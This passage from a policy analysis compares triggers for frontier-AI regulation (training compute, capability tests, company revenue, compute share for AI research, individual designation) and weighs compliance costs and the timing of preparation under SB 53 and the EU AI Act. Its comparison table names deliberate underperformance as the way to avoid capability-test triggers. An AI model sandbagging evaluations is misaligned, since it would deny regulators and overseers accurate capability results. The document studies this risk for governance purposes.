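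The US government has moved towards direct testing with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which provides for a classified benchmark. A serious weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train their models on the questions. Secrecy makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for developers to predict the result or dispute a bad question. A foreign developer may have no way to see the test. Officials could reduce these problems by publishing practice tasks of similar difficulty and letting developers test unfinished models, although each extra attempt would reveal a little about the benchmark.

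### Companies, budgets and individual decisions

Regulators could instead choose companies and apply safety duties to all their advanced models. Anthropic's framework partly does this by combining a compute threshold with a test of AI revenue or research spending. A purely company-based rule would cover an efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a distilled student model and a model the company never releases. The company would know from its accounts roughly when the duties would begin. It could try to avoid them by moving work to a separate firm, so the rule would have to include affiliates, as SB 53 does.

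This approach works best for large companies with many models. It fails if a small, poorly funded group trains a dangerous model cheaply, and it does not identify which of a company's models need extensive testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state before SB 53 became law, compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model and its impact. It describes general developer thresholds as undesirable and compute as the most attractive measure of cost, though best combined with other measures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

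Under a different company rule in California's November report, developers would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they give to AI systems that do AI research. The state could then cap that share. The rule targets the risk that worries McCandlish, because a company could make rapid progress through thousands of small experiments without ever starting a run of 10^26 operations. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think California could pass such a limit early in 2027.

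Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work. Capping the share of chips used for automated research also lets the number of chips grow. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for this research, and 400,000 if it doubled its fleet. Political support for the cap is also uncertain. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on the report, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when listing the parts he welcomed.

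Developers can forecast their spending on a single model, which SB 1047 included in its threshold, as easily as they can forecast its compute. Spending thresholds fail in much the same way as compute thresholds when algorithms improve, because developers can buy less computing for the same result. They also depend on prices, and a company that owns its chips could report a very low cost unless the law values them at market rates, as SB 1047 did.

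A regulator can also designate models one at a time, as the Commission can under Annex XIII. Developers would find it hard to evade a decision based on a model's capabilities, users and tools together. But they get little warning, and the regulator first has to notice the model. Designation is therefore a sensible backup for the few models that a numerical rule misses, but it would work poorly for supervising hundreds.

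| Trigger | Advance notice | Cost of applying it | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Months, from the training plan | Low | Distillation, or leaving work out of the count |
| Pre-training loss | Weeks or months, from smaller runs | Low | More reinforcement learning |
| Public capability test | Little before training ends | High | Deliberate underperformance |
| Classified capability test | Very little | High, with added security | Deliberate underperformance |
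| Company revenue or spending | Months, from accounts and budgets | Low | Moving work to a separate firm |
| Share of compute used for AI research | Months, from allocation plans | Moderate | Relabelling research |
| Spending on one model | Months, from the budget | Moderate | Undervaluing chips |
| Individual designation | Little or none | High for the regulator | Keeping the model out of sight |

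### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models often outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute. She thought nobody could predict which abilities will appear at which scale well enough to justify a fixed number. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and likely to fail. If governments kept using compute, she preferred thresholds that adjust over time and a risk score that includes other measures.

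Heim and Koessler reply that compute is only a first filter and that evaluations then assess risk more precisely. This addresses the criticism that compute measures risk badly, since a crude filter is acceptable if the evaluations are accurate. It doesn't address the criticism about capable small models, because models below the threshold aren't sent for evaluation. In 2024, defenders could fairly say that few dangerous models would fall below the threshold because the most capable models were also the largest. McCandlish's disclosure is the best evidence so far that this is no longer safe to assume at 10^26.

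The EU is better placed than California to deal with powerful models that fall below a compute threshold. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can still designate a model below it. SB 53 gives no regulator that power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law's definition however well it performs. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, with Anthropic's financial conditions, would probably cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described. A start-up that spent $200 million a year and built equally capable models would still be exempt.

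## How early to prepare, and what it costs

The argument for preparing before a model crosses a threshold depends on three claims: the work takes longer than the notice period, some records are lost for good, and starting late delays release. Each claim is true for only some developers.

### Where the argument holds

Whether a developer has enough time to prepare depends on how its model crosses the threshold. M1's developer approved the last round of reinforcement learning on 1 March, and the model would pass 10^25 FLOP on 14 May, 74 days later. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a cost estimate by a policy non-profit, allows five extra staff four months to evaluate a model of that size. Staff who started on the day of approval would finish about seven weeks after the model crossed the threshold.

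A large planned run leaves much more time to prepare. In the schedule counted back from release, the developer approves the successor 36 weeks ahead and runs the full evaluations in the last eight weeks, so four months of work fits easily. A small frontier developer in California needs even less time because its transparency report is short.

Lost records matter mainly when the total is close to a threshold. If a model took about 10^24 FLOP, its developer can be wrong by a factor of five and still know that it is below 10^25. Near the threshold, the compute used to generate synthetic data is the hardest to count. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the synthetic portions of a data set. That is believable for a team looking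 back at a finished data set, but tagging each generation job largely solves the problem. The Commission's final rule also makes counting easier because it includes rejected samples, so the developer needs only the total compute for each job, not the share spent on the samples it kept.

Starting preparation late delays release only if the rest of the product is ready first. If engineers need another two months to make the model cheap enough to sell, the developer can spend those months on evaluation without losing sales. A developer that is unprepared only for the EU rules can release elsewhere first and lose only EU revenue. Still, delays are easy to leave out of a budget. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), a paper on AI start-ups, lists them among the costs that founders overlook, along with the hours engineers spend answering regulators' questions, which companies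 record as research and development.

### Published estimates

The Future Society produced the most detailed estimate for general-purpose models, using San Francisco salaries, a rate of $3,000 a day for outside experts, and interviews with people at AI companies and evaluation groups. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it estimated about €480,000 for internal evaluations, €140,000 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of about €980,000 is 0.42% of the €234 million it expected a developer to invest in such a model. At 10^26 FLOP, the total rises to €1.4 million, which is 0.07% of the expected investment.

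The Future Society calls these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. Its percentages are low partly because it assumes the developer buys its chips. At the rental price Heim and Koessler use, the final run costs about $7 million, and compliance would add about 15%. If the development cost also includes the €41 million a year that The Future Society allows for staff, the share falls to about 2%, which is still small.

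A bigger problem is that The Future Society's estimate covers the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft rather than the final Act, and leaves out security. Keeping one security post staffed around the clock takes five employees. At €200,000 each, the lower of the two salaries used in the estimate, they would cost €1 million a year, about as much as everything the estimate includes.

Estimates for reporting alone are much lower. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security expected companies with models above 10^26 operations or very large clusters to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reports. It thought at most 15 companies would qualify. Rinehart (2025) divided the hours equally and got 333 per company in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

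Trade groups told the bureau that its total was too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $101 an hour, the rate California's economists assume for lawyers, the lower figure would pay for about 5,700 hours, more than the bureau expected the whole industry to spend.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. From their answers on several rules, he concludes that official figures are probably too low. For the federal reporting rule, though, one answer was below the official figure and another was close to it. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method for the RAISE Act before its amendment.

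| Estimate | Hours per developer, first year | Cost at $101 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official figure shared among 15 companies | 333 | $34,000 |
| Federal reporting rule, chatbots | 280 to 1,140 | $28,000 to $115,000 |
| RAISE Act before amendment, chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 | $108,000 to $284,000 |

For later years under the RAISE Act, the chatbots estimated 280 to 1,600 hours. A chatbot's guess about a law that no company has yet followed is weak evidence, but official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors found that one government estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

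California's legislators had less information about costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), analyzing an earlier version of SB 53, gave no figure for developers. It reported that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight positions and outside consultants.

Two other numbers are easy to misuse. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. For The Future Society's €234 million model, 17% would be about €40 million, but the estimate was made for AI systems, not for models of this size. The trade group CCIA has claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax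 revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is almost no help in estimating what a developer would pay.

### When early work pays for itself

None of these figures gives the full cost of preparing, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose a developer can do all the work early for $3 million. If it waits and the model crosses, the rushed work costs $5 million and the release slips by three months, at $10 million a month. Waiting therefore costs $35 million if the model crosses and nothing if it doesn't. Early work pays if

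p × $35 million > $3 million

where p is the chance of crossing. The break-even point is about 9%.

| Assumption | Saving from an early start if the model crosses | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $35 million | 9% |
| A late start delays release by one month | $15 million | 20% |
| A late start causes no delay | $5 million | 60% |
| Release slips by one month even after an early start | $25 million | 12% |
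| The developer has to redo half the early work | $33.5 million | 9% |

The answer depends mostly on the delay, so the $10 million a month should count only lost profit, excluding sales that are merely delayed. Having to redo half the early work hardly changes the result. This weakens the objection that systems built early may fit the wrong rule, at least for a company with a valuable release at stake.

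The calculation covers only when to start the work, since a developer that crosses the threshold has to comply whether it starts early or late. It assumes that a developer that isn't ready in time delays the model's release until the work is done. Releasing on time without the work would avoid the cost of delay but risk a fine.

If a small developer would pay $2 million for rushed work and lose $200,000 for each of three months' delay, waiting would cost it $2.6 million. If early preparation still costs $3 million, the developer would spend $400,000 more by preparing early, even if its model were certain to cross the threshold. Early work can cost more than late work because someone has to maintain the new systems in the meantime, while a developer that waits may find better templates and cheaper evaluators.

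A basic ledger could still be worthwhile. If it costs $50,000 and would save $500,000 in reconstructing records after a model crosses the threshold, the developer breaks even on average when the chance of crossing is 10%. The ledger is also useful if the model never crosses, because the developer can use it to show that the model stayed below the threshold.

The ledger may help most by letting a developer safely put off the expensive work. Suppose the larger company's chance of crossing is only 5%. Preparing everything now costs $3 million, and waiting costs $1.75 million on average. Instead, the company could spend $50,000 on a ledger and begin the $3 million programme only if it forecasts that a crossing is likely. If that happens one time in ten, and those cases include every real crossing, the average cost is $350,000. If the forecast misses one crossing in five, the average is still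 only about $700,000.

This works only if the warning comes early enough to finish the remaining work. A developer that often extends training at short notice gets little warning, so it should start the longest tasks sooner.

### Which tasks to start when

| Start | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Compute ledger, checkpoint lineage, log storage | They are cheap, and nobody can fully recreate the records later |
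| When a crossing is likely | Safety framework, baseline evaluations, security design | They take months, and later models can reuse most of the work |
| When a crossing is planned | Notification, outside evaluators, model and transparency reports | They depend on the particular model and its release date |

A crossing counts as likely when the high end of the forecast reaches about 77% of the threshold, the middle alert level in the earlier table. It counts as planned once someone approves training that is expected to take the model over the threshold.

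Security work sometimes has to start sooner. A developer that is about to build or lease a cluster should decide then how to separate its networks and whether it needs chips that support confidential computing, even if its forecast training compute is far below the threshold. It can staff the full monitoring team later.

If money is short, baseline evaluations are the easiest of the middle tasks to postpone, because the developer can save checkpoints now and test them later. However, it would also find problems with its test equipment later.

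### The case for waiting

Most AI bills never become law. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Utah's HB 286 had the same thresholds as SB 53 for compute (10^26) and revenue ($500 million). It would also have required large developers to publish child protection plans for some chatbots. The bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A developer that had already written a child protection plan for the bill would not have needed it to comply with Utah law.

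Bills can change shortly before they become law. Less than three weeks before SB 53 did, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made to it. Legislators had dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $200 million in revenue that spent that summer preparing a full safety protocol would have found in September that it needed only the lighter transparency report.

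Even an enacted law can change. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act this May with a law based on notices, and the privacy group EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. The proposed federal reporting rule would have required companies to report training planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Four months after the bureau proposed the rule, President Trump revoked the order behind it.

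These examples are good reasons to postpone work that fits only one bill, but weaker reasons to postpone a safety framework or incident plan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A developer that starts with what the leading companies already do is therefore unlikely to waste much work.

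The ledger is useful under almost any of these rules, and its cost column would help with bills like Michigan's House Bill 4668. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

Waiting for Congress to replace the state laws seems risky. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In November, Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force.

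Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress and now hold 30 governorships, six more than before. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, plans to reintroduce it next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). President Trump could still veto a federal bill, but the state duties would stay in place.

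Hoping for a higher EU threshold has not worked so far either. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025, but more than a year later it is still 10^25.

### Holding a model below the line

A developer can also avoid the cost by stopping training just short of a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect SB 53 to encourage this, or to make companies structure their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. The article names no company that has done either.

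Developers have a real incentive to stay below the EU threshold when a model would barely cross it. M1's planned total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so cutting its training by about 3% would keep it below the threshold. The model would be almost as good, and its developer would save perhaps $3 million, using the invented figures above. M1's successor is planned at 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so staying below would mean giving up about three quarters of its training. Few companies would accept a much weaker model to save that amount.

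Staying under the revenue threshold makes even less sense. A company about to earn $510 million would have to turn away $10 million in sales, while the highest estimate of the paperwork cost under New York's original bill is less than $300,000. SB 53's rule on affiliates also prevents the company from getting under the threshold by moving revenue to a sister company.

More troublingly, developers might skip safety training because its compute counts toward the total. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* warned of this, though its author also wanted a higher threshold and so had a reason to stress the danger. Safety training should rarely push a model over the EU threshold. If safety fine-tuning takes 1% of pre-training compute, it could do so only if the total was already above about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A heavier round of 10^24 FLOP could do so for any model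 already above 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

McCandlish's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models are below 10^26 FLOP is not good evidence that Anthropic limits training compute to avoid regulatory duties. He attributes it to efficiency, and some of the models are far below the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid the duties would have no reason to stay that far below. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, as "most" suggests, it is a frontier developer anyway, and keeping another model below the threshold would mainly spare it from publishing a transparency report.

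If developers were limiting training compute to stay below a threshold, unusually many models would fall just below it and unusually few just above. Outsiders can't check this reliably because companies rarely publish their training compute, and notifications to the Commission cover only models above the threshold. The AI Office could check more reliably by using the technical documentation for closed models to count those between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
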